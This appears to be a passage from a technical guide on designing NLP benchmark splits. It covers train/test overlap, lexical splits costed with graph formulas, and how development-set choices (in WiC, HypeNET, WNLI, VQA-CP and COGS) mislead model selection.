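These systems are long out of date, but their results show what a single score can hide. T5-11B scored highest on repeated questions but far below the searching systems on all others. BART scored 26.5 overall, which was no better than copying, and it almost never produced a correct answer that was not in its training data.

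The differences between the columns reflect more than memory, because questions whose answers are not in the training set may be harder for any system. Lewis and colleagues expect fewer of these questions to have frequent answers, such as countries and public figures. Similarly, the novel purchase descriptions in Gupta's data were mostly rare ones.

### Two parts that can each be new

Morphological inflection is the task of producing a form of a word from its dictionary form, or lemma, and a set of grammatical features. For the lemma "eat" and the feature "past", the answer is "ate". A test item's lemma and feature set can each be seen or unseen in training, which makes four strata. Suppose the training set contains only "seeing", the present participle of "see", and "sat", the past of "sit". The next table gives a test item for each stratum and the average accuracies of two systems, CLUZH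 and UBC, on the languages with large training sets. Both systems competed in the contest that *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0* (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) describes.

| Test item | Lemma seen | Features seen | CLUZH | UBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see, past | yes | yes | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| eat, past | no | yes | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| sit, infinitive | yes | no | 41.4% | 50.6% |
| run, third person singular present | no | no | 60.3% | 66.2% |

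Unseen features hurt both systems' performance far more than unseen lemmas did. Strangely, both did better when neither the lemma nor the features had appeared in training than when only the lemma had. Kodner and colleagues could not explain this but suspect it comes from how they split the data. Some groups of test items are also very small. In Assamese, only 21 of the 1,990 test items had unseen features, yet each language counts equally in the average.

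A random split hides the problem with unseen feature sets, because nearly every feature set appears in training. When more of them are missing from training, the score can depend largely on the share of test items whose feature set was seen. In an earlier contest, 39.6% of the Turkish test items had a seen feature set at the smallest training size, and the best system scored 39.5%. For Azeri, a close relative of Turkish, the figures were 71% and 65%. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that Azeri was much easier to inflect.

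In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023) tested four systems on six languages. With the larger training sets, accuracy was about 50 points lower for unseen feature sets than for seen ones. The difference between seen and unseen lemmas was less than 2 points.

Some of the 50-point gap could arise because new combinations of features are harder to predict. In a language like Spanish, a form sometimes can't be worked out from its features. New combinations should be easier to predict in Turkish and Swahili, where most features have their own ending or prefix. But the gap was 52 points for Turkish and 39 for Swahili, compared with 36 for German, so this difficulty doesn't explain much of it.

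The effect of unseen lemmas is more controversial, though there is good reason to expect one. A system trained on the German plural "Kinder" (children) can easily form the dative plural "Kindern", but one that has never seen any form of the word has to guess which of several plural endings it takes. Goldman and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy fell by an average of 30 points when they replaced the usual random split with one in which the training and test sets shared no lemmas.

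Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, investigated why the estimates differ so much. For each of 36 languages, they made one training set and a test set in which exactly half the items had a lemma seen in training, so they could test the same trained system on both kinds of item. Average accuracy over three systems was 92.2% on seen lemmas and 80.9% on unseen ones, a gap of 11 points. Lemmas went into training at random, so the seen and unseen ones should have been about equally difficult.

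In the experiment by Goldman and colleagues, by contrast, the training set changed along with the test set. A random split puts at least one form of almost every lemma in training. Their lemma split put only 70% of the lemmas in training, so the systems trained on about 29% fewer lemmas, although the number of training items hardly changed. Payne and Kodner found that training on fewer lemmas mainly hurts accuracy on unseen lemmas.

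They present this as the reason the 30-point figure is too high, but they estimate that it accounts for only 2.5 points on average, and 4.9 for the most affected system. Most of the difference between 30 and 11 points must have other causes. Goldman and colleagues included many languages with little data (the median language had 141 training lemmas, against 1,015 for Payne and Kodner) and a weaker system that Payne and Kodner left out.

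The gap between 11 points and less than 2 still needs explaining. In Payne and Kodner's test sets, 99.5% of items had features seen in training, compared with about half in the six-language study. Payne and Kodner suggest that knowing the lemma may help only when the features are familiar too. The contest results partly fit this, since a seen lemma was worth about 4 points when the features were also seen. If they are right, the effect of unseen lemmas depends on how many test items also have unseen features, so no single number describes it.

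### Testing whether overlap inflates the score

A test set can overlap heavily with the training set without inflating scores much. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell correct from faulty autoformalisations, which are translations of problems from ordinary language into formal logic. Their benchmark has 950 translations of 197 problems. When they compared the texts, they found that 298 of the translations (31.4%) had a problem statement that also appeared in training under another identifier. No identifier occurs in both training and test, and elsewhere in the paper they call the problems strictly disjoint.

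They then scored the model without those rows. AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen faulty one, was .961 on all rows and .955 on the 652 others. One likely reason for the small difference is that the problem statement does not determine the label. Each problem has nearly five translations on average, and many problems probably have both correct and faulty ones. A repeated statement is then like a repeated target word in WiC whose labels are well mixed.

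Other designers can follow the same procedure, with a few additions. They first mark every test item that overlaps with training, using a separate mark for each kind of overlap, such as a seen target word or a near-duplicate context. Then they score the marked and unmarked items separately. If a share *s* of the items is marked, and accuracy is *S* on those and *N* on the rest, the overall accuracy exceeds *N* by

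overall accuracy − *N* = *s*(*S* − *N*)

The separate scores matter because a small change in the overall score can hide a large gap between marked and unmarked items. If 5% of the items are marked and the model scores 40 points higher on them than on the rest, removing them lowers the overall score by only 2 points. Singh and colleagues give no separate score for the repeated rows. If we treat AUROC like accuracy, which is only roughly right, their .006 difference would correspond to a gap of about .02.

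The marked items may also be easier than the others. Designers can compare the two groups' length, label balance and word frequency, but a better check is to run a comparison model that never trained on the benchmark, as Larson and Leach did with scanned pages. Suppose a model trained on the benchmark gets 85% of the marked items and 70% of the others right, while the comparison model gets 66% and 60%. The gap is 15 points for the first model and 6 for the second, so about 9 points appear to come from the overlap. If 40% of the items are marked, the overlap adds 3.6 points to the overall score. This estimate assumes that easier items raise both models' scores equally and that the comparison model's training data did not contain the items. Such exposure is hard to rule out for models trained on web text, and *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark of Greek inflection, favors rare words for this reason.

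Benchmarks are mainly used to compare models, so the last step is to check whether the models rank the same in both groups. In the six-language inflection study, the overall ranking of the four systems usually did not hold within the strata. On average, one system led on seen feature sets and another on unseen ones. Such rankings are unstable when strata are small. They also vary with the choice of items, so a ranking from a single split with many unseen feature sets is weak evidence. Kodner and colleagues divided the same data at random five times. With the larger training sets, the highest and lowest accuracies differed by an average of 4 points for ordinary random splits and 13 points when about half the test items had unseen feature sets.

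Even an inflation of .006 can matter when two models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues also report an AUROC of .956 for a version of their model trained without specially selected difficult examples, which is .005 below the version trained with them. That gap is smaller than the change from removing the repeated rows, and they give no score for the weaker version on the 652 other rows, so the overlap might account for the better version's lead. The overlap is very unlikely to account for the better version's lead over a method that takes a vote among five answers, which scored .863.

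## Splits in which the sets share no words

If the sets share too many words, a designer can use a lexical split, which gives each set its own vocabulary. Levy and colleagues lost about half of their data this way, but designers can estimate the loss in advance and sometimes reduce it.

### Words as nodes, items as edges

A dataset of word pairs can be represented as a graph, in which each word is a point, called a node, and each pair is a line, called an edge, joining its two words. To make a lexical split, the designer divides the words among the sets. Each pair goes into the set that contains both its words, and the designer has to discard any pair whose words are in different sets.

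Suppose a dataset has four true pairs, (cat, animal), (dog, animal), (apple, fruit) and (banana, fruit), and two mismatched ones, (cat, fruit) and (banana, animal). The table shows two ways to divide the six words.

| Words in one set | Words in the other set | Pairs kept | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, fruit | apple, banana, animal | 2, both false | 4 |
| cat, dog, animal | apple, banana, fruit | 4, all true | 2 |

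The split in the bottom row keeps twice as many pairs, but it is useless as a benchmark because every remaining label is "true". Mismatched pairs tend to connect words from different topics, so a split that keeps each topic in one set discards many of them. A designer can avoid this by splitting the true pairs first and then making new mismatched pairs within each set.

Each WiC item has only one target word, so it belongs to a single node. Splitting by target word before building the sets would therefore discard no items. Repairing the published sets would discard many, because about 426 target words occur in both the training and test sets. At the average of 4.3 training items per word, removing those words from training would delete about 1,800 of the 5,428 training items. No split could also separate all the words in the contexts, since almost every English sentence shares words like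 "the" with others.

### What a random division costs

Suppose the designer assigns each word to a set at random, with probability *p*₁ for the first set, *p*₂ for the second and so on. A pair survives in set *i* only if both of its words land there, which has probability *pᵢ*². The expected fraction of pairs kept is therefore

*K* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

The designer usually starts from the shares *r*₁, *r*₂, … that each set should have of the kept pairs, for example 70% for training. Set *i* holds a fraction *pᵢ*² of all pairs, which should equal *rᵢK*, so *pᵢ* = √(*rᵢK*). These probabilities must add up to 1, which gives √*K* × (√*r*₁ + √*r*₂ + …) = 1, and hence

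*K* = 1 / (√*r*₁ + √*r*₂ + …)²

| Planned shares | Words assigned to each set | Pairs kept | Left for training | Left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80/20 | 67%, 33% | 56% | 44% | 11% |
| 90/10 | 75%, 25% | 63% | 56% | 6% |
| 70/25/5 | 54%, 32%, 14% | 41% | 29% | 10% |
| 60/20/20 | 46%, 27%, 27% | 36% | 22% | 7% |

The 70/25/5 row can be compared with a real dataset. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* introduced HypeNET, a system for recognising category relations, with a dataset of 70,679 word pairs. The dataset's builders, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, gave the training, test and validation sets separate vocabularies and aimed for shares of roughly 70%, 25% and 5%. They kept 28,295 pairs, or 40%, close to the predicted 41%. Even a small validation set greatly reduces the number of pairs kept,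 since two sets with shares of 75% and 25% would have kept about 54%.

The formula gives an average over many random divisions. A single division will come close to that average only if the words occur in similar numbers of pairs, so that no word has a large share of them. Suppose 75% of the words go into training and "animal" occurs in hundreds of pairs. About 75% of those pairs are kept if "animal" is put in the training set, but only about 25% if it is put in the test set.

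Items with more words cost more. If an item contains *m* words that the split must separate, the same argument gives

*K* = 1 / (*r*₁^(1/*m*) + *r*₂^(1/*m*) + …)^*m*

With one word, as in WiC, *K* is 1 and the designer loses no items. With three words and shares of 70/25/5, only 15% of the items are left.

### Losing fewer pairs

The simplest way to discard fewer pairs is to make the test set smaller. Levy and colleagues divided the surviving pairs equally between training and test, which leaves about a quarter of the original pairs for training. Shwartz and colleagues, in the study that found no dramatic drop in scores, used a 90/10 split and discarded only about 30%. The formula predicts a loss of 37.5% for that split, so most of the improvement on Levy and colleagues' 50% comes from the uneven sizes. Putting heavily connected words in the larger set could account for the rest, though it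 would also leave fewer common categories to test. The 90/10 split also makes the test set small. BLESS has 1,337 true pairs, and a tenth of the surviving 70% is only about 94 pairs.

A better division of the words can save more. Finding the best one is computationally hard for large graphs, so designers use approximate methods such as the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, which dates from 1970. It starts with any division into two sets and looks for the two words, one from each set, whose exchange would save the most pairs. For words *a* and *b*, the saving is

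*D*ₐ + *D*_b − 2*c*

where *D* is the number of a word's pairs that cross between the sets minus the number that do not, and *c* is the number of pairs that join *a* to *b*. In the upper row of the small example, "fruit" has two crossing pairs and one within its set, so its *D* is 1. The same is true of "animal". No pair joins them, so exchanging them saves two pairs and produces the lower row. The algorithm continues until it has moved every word once, even if some exchanges make things temporarily worse. It then returns to the best division it found and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement.

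Rodriguez and colleagues used this algorithm for the strictest split on which they trained a small language model. They kept 2,676 training pairs and 419 test pairs. Their split by category word alone contains 4,018 pairs. If that is the whole dataset, the algorithm kept 77% of it, while a random division in the same proportions would have kept about 59%.

Cross-validation can recover some of the discarded pairs. It divides the data into several parts, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, divided the vocabulary instead of the items into four folds. In each round, they tested on pairs with both words in one fold, trained on pairs with neither word in that fold, and left out the rest.

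If the folds are random and equal, each round uses about 56% of the pairs for training and 6% for testing, as in the 90/10 row of the table. A pair left out of one round can be used for training in another, but it can be used for testing only if its two words share a fold, which is true of about a quarter of the pairs. Cao and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times. If they drew new folds each time, about 94% of the pairs would have appeared in a test set at least once (1 − .75¹⁰).

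### Separating only one of the two words

A designer who worries mainly about category words can put different category words in each set and let the other words repeat. This discards no pairs, because each pair has only one category word. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for their second split, reserving ten of their dataset's 44 categories for the test, including "vehicle", "musical instrument" and "kitchen tool".

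The resulting test set had 1,005 pairs but only ten categories. If the within-category correlation were .1, those pairs would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones under the design-effect formula from the section on caps. All ten categories are kinds of man-made objects, so the test does not show how well the model handles new categories of food or animals.

Keeping only one word of each test pair out of training may also leave a shortcut through the other. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues (2020), who trained a small classifier to recognise category relations from the word vectors of BERT, a language model. Accuracy was below .60, close to chance, when neither word of a test pair had occurred in training, but above .90 when only the category word was new. The experiment used 576 pairs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

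### When almost everything is connected

Designers can avoid discarding items by keeping each connected component in a single set. A connected component consists of all the items linked by a chain of shared properties. This works only if the components are small.

Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, ran into the limit with 1,833 items about moving database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Each item pairs an Oracle snippet with a related PostgreSQL example, which serves as the reference answer. Many snippets share an answer, so there are only 664 distinct answers. The snippets also belong to documentation families. Keeping items together if they shared an answer or a family joined 1,754 of them (96%) into one component, which is too large to put on one side of any reasonable split.

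Random graphs behave in a similar way. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1960 that once the nodes of a large random graph have more than one edge each on average, a single connected component usually contains a substantial share of the nodes. Here each reference answer has 2.8 items on average, and those items can link it to several families, each with other answers. Adding a second property to a grouping rule can therefore merge hundreds of small groups into one.

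Grynets and colleagues grouped items by reference answer alone. This gave 664 components, the largest with 51 items, and no answer appeared on both sides of the split. Under the original split, 72% of the test items had a reference answer that also occurred in training, and a program that copied the answer of the most similar training item outscored the best language-model system. The scores were .222 and .163 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference. Under the new split, a language model without any memory of the training items outscored copying, .149 to .119.

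In the new split, 88 of the 113 test families also occur in training. Copying the most similar item's answer scored higher than copying a random item's (.119 against .078), so resemblance between snippets still helped.

They could also have divided both answers and families at random and discarded the crossing items. With their planned shares of 60/20/20, about 660 items would remain by the formula, roughly 400 of them for training and 130 for testing. That would have been enough for training, since the new run learned from only 301 items. But the test set would have shrunk from 374 items to about 130, making small differences between systems harder to detect.

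Even a split without shared answers can give too much weight to one group of items. In the new test set, 42 items had the same reference answer and accounted for 88% of the average gain from giving the system a memory of earlier work. When Grynets and colleagues counted each answer once, the gain was .005, with a 95% interval from −.003 to .017.

### What counts as the same word

A lexical split depends on a rule for deciding when two strings are the same word. If "body" is in the training set and "bodies" is in the test set, the two sets share no spelling, but a model can easily apply what it learned about "body" to "bodies". Cao and colleagues therefore split their data by lemma, or dictionary form, which keeps all forms of a word in the same set. Their data contain 10,953 different spellings but only 8,159 lemmas.

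Their dataset also shows that items can far outnumber the words they come from. They wanted to know whether a language model's vectors reveal how two words are related, for example as opposites or as part and whole. Such a model gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so each pair of occurrences is a separate item. The 769,979 items for one direction of the category relation come from only 6,123 pairs of lemmas, about 126 items per pair. A random split of the items would have put nearly every pair of words on both sides.

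The lemma split leaves very few pairs to test for rare relations. The dataset has 95,066 items about opposites but only 125 pairs of lemmas. With four random folds, each test set would contain about eight of those pairs. Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times because the mix of relations could vary so much between folds.

Sets that share no lemmas can still contain related words. "Teach" and "teacher" are different lemmas, as are "car" and "automobile". Compounds such as "kitchen tool" and "garden tool" also differ as strings but share their most informative word. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided separating them by placing both in the test set along with "tool". Some models also build a word's vector from smaller pieces. fastText, which Cao and colleagues used as a baseline, averages the vectors of these pieces, so two words with a common stem start out similar even if only one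 was in the training set. A designer can merge related words into one node, but every merger adds connections to the graph and makes it harder to divide.

### What a drop in the score measures

Scores are usually lower on a lexical split than on a random one, but HypeNET's results show why the difference is not a reliable measure of memorisation.

HypeNET reads the path of words and grammatical links that connects two words in a sentence, such as "is a" in "parrot is a bird". Its neural network turns each path into a vector and averages the vectors over all the Wikipedia sentences that contain both words. The combined version also receives a vector for each word. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan took their pairs from WordNet and three other databases, with four false pairs for every true one. The words in the false pairs are related in some other way, so a model cannot succeed just by recognising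 that two words are related. The table gives F1 on the two splits.

| Method | Random split | Lexical split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact paths | .589 | .556 | .033 |
| Paths with some words replaced by general symbols | .676 | .624 | .052 |
| HypeNET, paths only | .761 | .660 | .101 |
| Best classifier on word vectors | .746 | .637 | .109 |
| HypeNET, paths and word vectors | .901 | .700 | .201 |
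| SLQS | .589 | .464 | .125 |

As in Levy and colleagues' experiment, part of the drop may come from having less training data. Here the training set shrank by 59%, from 49,475 pairs to 20,335.

SLQS provides a more direct check, because it does not learn about individual words from the labelled pairs. It compares how general the typical contexts of the two words are and accepts a pair if the second word seems sufficiently more general. Only the cut-off and the number of contexts were tuned on labelled data. SLQS therefore cannot have memorised "animal", but its F1 still fell by .125, more than the F1 of the classifier on word vectors did.

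The higher cut-off for the lexical split can't easily explain the whole fall in SLQS's score. Raising a cut-off lowers recall and normally raises precision, but here both fell, recall from .737 to .610 and precision from .491 to .375. The pairs in the lexical test set were probably harder for SLQS, or fewer of them were true. Even so, SLQS's F1 drop of .125 shouldn't be subtracted from every other method's drop, because the classifier on exact paths lost only .033, so the new test set was not equally hard for all methods.

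*HyperLex* offers further evidence that a lexical split changes the test items. The scores of a word-frequency method, which was not trained on people's ratings, correlated with those ratings at .299 on the random test set and .199 on the lexical one. For two methods based on WordNet, the correlation rose from .189 to .255 and from .212 to .261. Verbs made up 17.3% of the random test set and 26.4% of the lexical one, which may explain some of these changes. People agreed with each other about equally well on both sets, so the lexical items were not simply more ambiguous.

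Rodriguez and colleagues' splits differ in the same way. Before any training on the dataset, the correlation between their model's two ways of judging a pair was .764 on the random test set, .818 on the one with new category words and .759 on the one with no shared words. After training, it was above .92 on all three, with gains of .178, .105 and .174 respectively. The gains do not shrink steadily as the sets share fewer words, which would be odd if they came mainly from memorizing words.

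Comparing the two versions of HypeNET within each split is more informative than measuring the drop between splits, because both versions then have the same training and test pairs. Adding word vectors to the paths raised F1 by .140 on the random split but by only .040 on the lexical split. Recall rose from .716 to .890 on the random split, where the words were familiar, but fell slightly on the lexical split, from .632 to .617, where they were new. Much of the vectors' benefit therefore seems to depend on having seen the words in training, although the lexical split's smaller training set may also have made the vectors harder to use.

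The version with paths only still lost .101, although it never receives the two words themselves. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute this to over-generalisation. On the random split, the network learned specific patterns such as "X is a Y published", which fits magazines, and "X is a Y produced", which fits films. On the lexical split, it learned only "X is a Y" for these cases, which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem". The explanation is plausible, but the specific patterns are also tied to category words. If "magazine" is not in the training set, the network gets less evidence that "published" is a useful clue. This dependence on shared words is looser than memorising a label, and more useful, because the pattern does connect the two words.

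The discarded pairs could help to separate these causes. A designer could keep the lexical test set fixed and train two models on the same number of pairs, one using only pairs without test words and the other including some of the discarded pairs, which contain one test word each. Since the test items and the amount of training data would be the same, a difference in the scores would come mostly from the shared words.

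### Whether a test should use only new words

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan also question whether a lexical split is the right test. Levy and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier can recognise the relation between two words without relying on words remembered from training. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan reply that in ordinary use, a new pair usually contains at least one familiar word. The system can then use an estimate of how likely that word is to be a category, which they call its "prior probability". They regard this information as useful and think that pairs of two unknown words are too rare to justify a lexical split, though they did not measure how rare such pairs are.

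Part of the objection concerns training more than testing. A developer can run the lexical test on a model trained on the reduced set, then train a final model on all the pairs. The test score will probably underestimate the final model's performance on familiar words, but the developer can still use it to answer the question that Levy and colleagues asked.

The prior helps if it also holds in use. Suppose 90% of the training pairs that end in "animal" are true. If the same proportion holds in use, accepting such a pair without other evidence is right nine times out of ten. But the 90% reflects how the benchmark's builders chose the false pairs. Somebody who searches a large vocabulary for names of animals might find that only 5% of the candidates are correct. If a sentence then provides evidence that is ten times as likely for a true pair as for a false one, the probability that the pair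 is true is about 34% with the 5% prior, but a model using the benchmark's 90% prior would put it at about 99%.

Shwartz later took a more critical view of the prior in the study with Santus and Schlechtweg. They concluded that classifiers on word vectors mainly learn this prior, which makes them sensitive to the mix of examples in a particular dataset and less reliable in real applications. They also trained a classifier on the scores of many untrained measures, and it performed dramatically worse on a different test set. They were more optimistic about methods that use the paths between words, as HypeNET does. The two views of the prior are compatible if a model combines the prior with evidence about the pair itself, which the classifiers that Levy and colleagues tested mostly lacked.

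A benchmark can serve both views by keeping the discarded pairs as a separate test set. If 75% of the words are training words, about 56% of the pairs contain two training words, 38% contain one and 6% contain none. The designer can train on most of the pairs with two training words, then test separately on the rest of these, on the pairs with one training word and on the pairs with none. The pairs with one or two training words represent the use that Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan have in mind, and the pairs with none provide the test Levy and colleagues wanted. All three test groups still need mismatched pairs such as (banana, animal).

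## What the development set should share with training

Before testing, developers use the development set to choose a model's size, its cut-off and when to stop training. If the development set shares words with the training set, these choices may favour a model that memorises words, even when a lexical split keeps training words out of the test set.

### How the choice flips

Suppose a developer has two models for WiC. Model A has memorised the usual label of each training word. It gets 90% of items right if the target word occurs in training and 60% if the word is new. Model B relies on the sentences and gets 75% right in both cases. If a fraction *d* of the development items have target words that occur in training, A's accuracy is 60 + 30*d* per cent, so A scores higher than B whenever *d* is above one half.

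| Development set | Items with a seen word | Model A | Model B | Choice | Its accuracy on new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the training items | 95% | 88.5% | 75% | A | 60% |
| Overlap like that of WiC's test set | 36% | 70.8% | 75% | B | 75% |
| Only new words | 0% | 60% | 75% | B | 75% |

The badly chosen development set leads the developer to discard B, and readers may conclude that the task is harder than it is. The development set does not inflate the test score, since 60% correctly measures A on new words. A would be the right choice for a product in which 80% of the words are familiar, where it would get 84% right.

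WiC avoids the mismatch because Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados built the development set under the same rules as the test set. They report the 36% word overlap for the test set only, but anyone can calculate it for the development set.

### A third vocabulary for HypeNET

Levy and colleagues took the development pairs for their lexical split from the training part. When Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan built the HypeNET dataset, they noticed that tuning on such a development set rewards memorisation and leads to worse results on new words. They therefore gave their development set its own vocabulary, as they explain in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*.

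They don't report scores for both kinds of development set on the same test, so the size of the effect is unknown. The settings they chose are weak evidence for an effect. The classifier on word vectors did best with 300 numbers per word on the random split and 100 on the lexical split. For the version of HypeNET that uses only paths, the best vector size fell from 100 to 50. Smaller vectors leave less room for facts about individual words, but the lexical training set was also much smaller, which could itself favour smaller vectors. The combined version of HypeNET, whose score dropped most between the splits, had the same settings on both.

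Using a third vocabulary reduced the amount of data and shrank the development set from 3,534 pairs to 1,350, which makes close comparisons between settings less reliable.

### WNLI, where memorising lowers the score

WNLI shows what happens when repeated text has the opposite label. It is one of nine tasks in *GLUE*, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Each item pairs a sentence containing an ambiguous pronoun with a second sentence that replaces the pronoun with one of the people or things it could refer to. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first.

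In an invented example, "Tom had broken the vase" follows from "Tom apologised to Paul because he had broken the vase", but not from "Tom scolded Paul because he had broken the vase". If one item is in the training set and the other in the development set, a model that has memorised the training label for "Tom had broken the vase" gets the development item wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute these repeats to "a data quirk" and call the development set adversarial.

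Their results suggest that models memorised. Six models trained on all nine tasks together got between 9.9% and 32.4% of the WNLI development items right. Reversing every answer from the lowest-scoring model would have given 90.1%. Six similar models trained on WNLI alone scored between 54.9% and 60.6%.

The way Wang and colleagues selected the models probably explains much of this difference. They chose among runs of the nine-task models by the average score on all tasks, so WNLI had little influence. For the other models, they chose the run that scored best on WNLI, which penalised runs that had memorised the training set. The models selected by WNLI score had not necessarily learned the task, however. Seven of them scored exactly 56.3%, or 40 of the 71 development items, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time.

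The test set contained new examples based on fiction books, and 65.1% of its items had the same label. No model's own predictions were more accurate than choosing that label every time, so Wang and colleagues used it as every model's prediction. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that no later system on the public leaderboard had beaten 65.1% either, and that several papers attributed this to a broken task. *Human vs. Muppet* instead attributes it to the small training set of 634 pairs and the lack of simple cues, and notes that people did very well on the test.

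This explanation gained support when *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) reported that BERT, after training on other pronoun problems, did better than always predicting the most frequent label. Its authors believed no earlier model had done so. The task was therefore solvable, even though its development set was a poor guide. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) notes that omitting development scores for WNLI became standard practice.

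### A development set that copies the test's peculiarity

One remedy is to make the development set differ from training in the same way as the test set, but this works badly if developers can exploit that difference, as happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures.

VQA-CP is designed to penalise models that answer from the question without using the picture. It groups the items of an older dataset by answer and by the opening words of the question, then assigns each group to training or test, so answers that are common for a type of question in training tend to be rare in the test. It has no development set, so most developers used the test set to choose between models.

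Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easily a method could exploit this. One of their programs ignores the picture and uses only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer occurs in training for that type of question, then guesses the rare answers more often than the common ones. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions in the test set and in training items they had set aside.

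| Method | Set-aside training items | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Guess answers as often as they occur in training | 70.1% | 25.9% |
| Guess rare training answers more often | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary trained model | 79.5% | 43.0% |

The second program beat every published method on these test questions without understanding them. Testing it on the held-out training items reveals this, because its shortcut doesn't work on them.

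Tuning can push real methods in the same direction. Teney and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for answering correctly when a question was paired with a random picture. When they raised the penalty's weight from 5 to 12, accuracy on the whole test set rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. But it fell from 59.3% to 54.2% on held-out training items, and from 46.0% to 44.2% on test questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number, which are the hardest to guess. A developer who looked only at the overall test score would choose 12, although 5 seems to give the better model.

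A separate development set with the same reversal would not have prevented this. It would have kept developers from fitting particular test items, but the program that guesses rare answers would have scored best on both sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, raises a similar objection to tuning on the kind of data a model is supposed to handle without preparation, and says developers should usually take the development set from the same source as the training set.

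A new vocabulary is harder to exploit than a reversal of the labels, because knowing that the test words will be new does not reveal which answers are correct, while knowing that common answers will become rare does. WNLI's development set has the same weakness as VQA-CP, since a program could do well on it by remembering the training labels and reversing them.

### When every model gets full marks

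Taking the development set from the training data causes a separate problem, even if no model memorises individual words. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found this problem in COGS, a task where models translate English sentences into logical formulas. COGS has a development set drawn from the same distribution as the training data and a test set that differs systematically from it.

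Csordás and colleagues trained networks with three ways of scaling the numbers that represent words and their positions. The three versions had test accuracies of 62%, 78% and 80%, but all scored 100% on the ordinary development set, so those scores could not be used to choose between them.

The COGS development set also gave a bad signal for when to stop training. COGS checked accuracy on it every 500 steps and stopped after five checks without improvement. A network soon gets nearly everything right on that set, but its test accuracy can keep rising for thousands of steps. Some networks stopped this way had less than half the test accuracy they would have reached with more training. When Csordás and colleagues ran the original program without early stopping, test accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Other changes to the training raised it to 81%.

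The 81% may slightly overestimate accuracy on new data, because Csordás and colleagues had looked at test results while investigating the problem. The 65% is clearer evidence about early stopping, since they changed nothing else, but the baseline was very unstable. With early stopping, a different random starting point could reduce test accuracy to 2.5%.

A better development set would not help if developers used the wrong measure on it. On COGS and another task, accuracy on the unusual items rose during training, but so did the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The loss rose because it increased on the networks' wrong answers faster than it fell on their right ones. A developer who stopped training at the lowest loss would therefore have stopped too early.

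Later studies do not support a general rule against early stopping. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) compared methods of adjusting a network's parameters. With Adam, a popular method, early stopping made little difference to accuracy on data unlike the training data, but with SGD, a simpler method, it kept that accuracy from falling.

Special development scores don't always help either. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and tested them on new combinations of familiar properties, such as shape and colour. None of the several measures they tried for selecting models for this test worked better than ordinary development accuracy. Ordinary accuracy was probably a weak guide too, because almost every model was perfect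 on ordinary test items.

### Too few groups to go round

Having separate development and test sets requires enough different material to fill both. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes a benchmark of 400 tasks for programs that answer questions from a company's database. Lee wrote the tasks from templates and kept each family of related templates in one set, with 240 tasks for building the system, 80 for development and 80 for testing.

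When a task is ambiguous, the program should ask what the user means. A word like "revenue" may match two measures the company has defined, or a question may use a term the company has not defined. The 16 ambiguous test tasks came from only two families, both with undefined terms. Every family in which a word matched two defined measures had gone into the other sets, so the test set didn't cover the program's main method for detecting ambiguity.

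This can easily happen by chance. If there were eight families, four of each type, and the designer drew two at random for the test, both would be of the same type 43% of the time. Designers can prevent it by dividing the families of each type among the three sets, which requires at least three families per type. If a type has fewer, the designer has to write more or stop claiming that the benchmark tests that type.

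The development set was also too small for some of the choices Lee based on it. One version of the program declined to answer when its confidence was low, or passed the question to a larger model. It got 59 of the 80 development tasks right, and the version without this step got 58. On the test set it got 43 right, compared with 45. Neither difference is reliable. If two systems disagree on a tenth of the items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(.1/*n*), which is 3.5 percentage points for 80 items even if the items are independent.

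Lee used the development set seven times and warns that scores on it are too optimistic. The program scored 20 points lower on the test set than on the development set. But a larger model given only a direct prompt also scored 17.5 points lower, so most of the drop probably came from harder test families, not from tuning.

### The choices and their costs

| Development set | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
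| Random sample of the training data | Easy to make, and reveals a loss of ordinary skill | Rewards memorisation and may give every model full marks |
| New words, under the same rule as the test | Favours models that cope with new words | Loses data to a third vocabulary and may invite tuning to the rule |
| A milder or different change from training than in the test | Makes it harder to tune to one peculiarity | May be a poor guide to the test |
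| Two sets, one ordinary and one with new words | Shows what a gain on one kind of item costs on the other | Needs more data and a rule for combining the scores |

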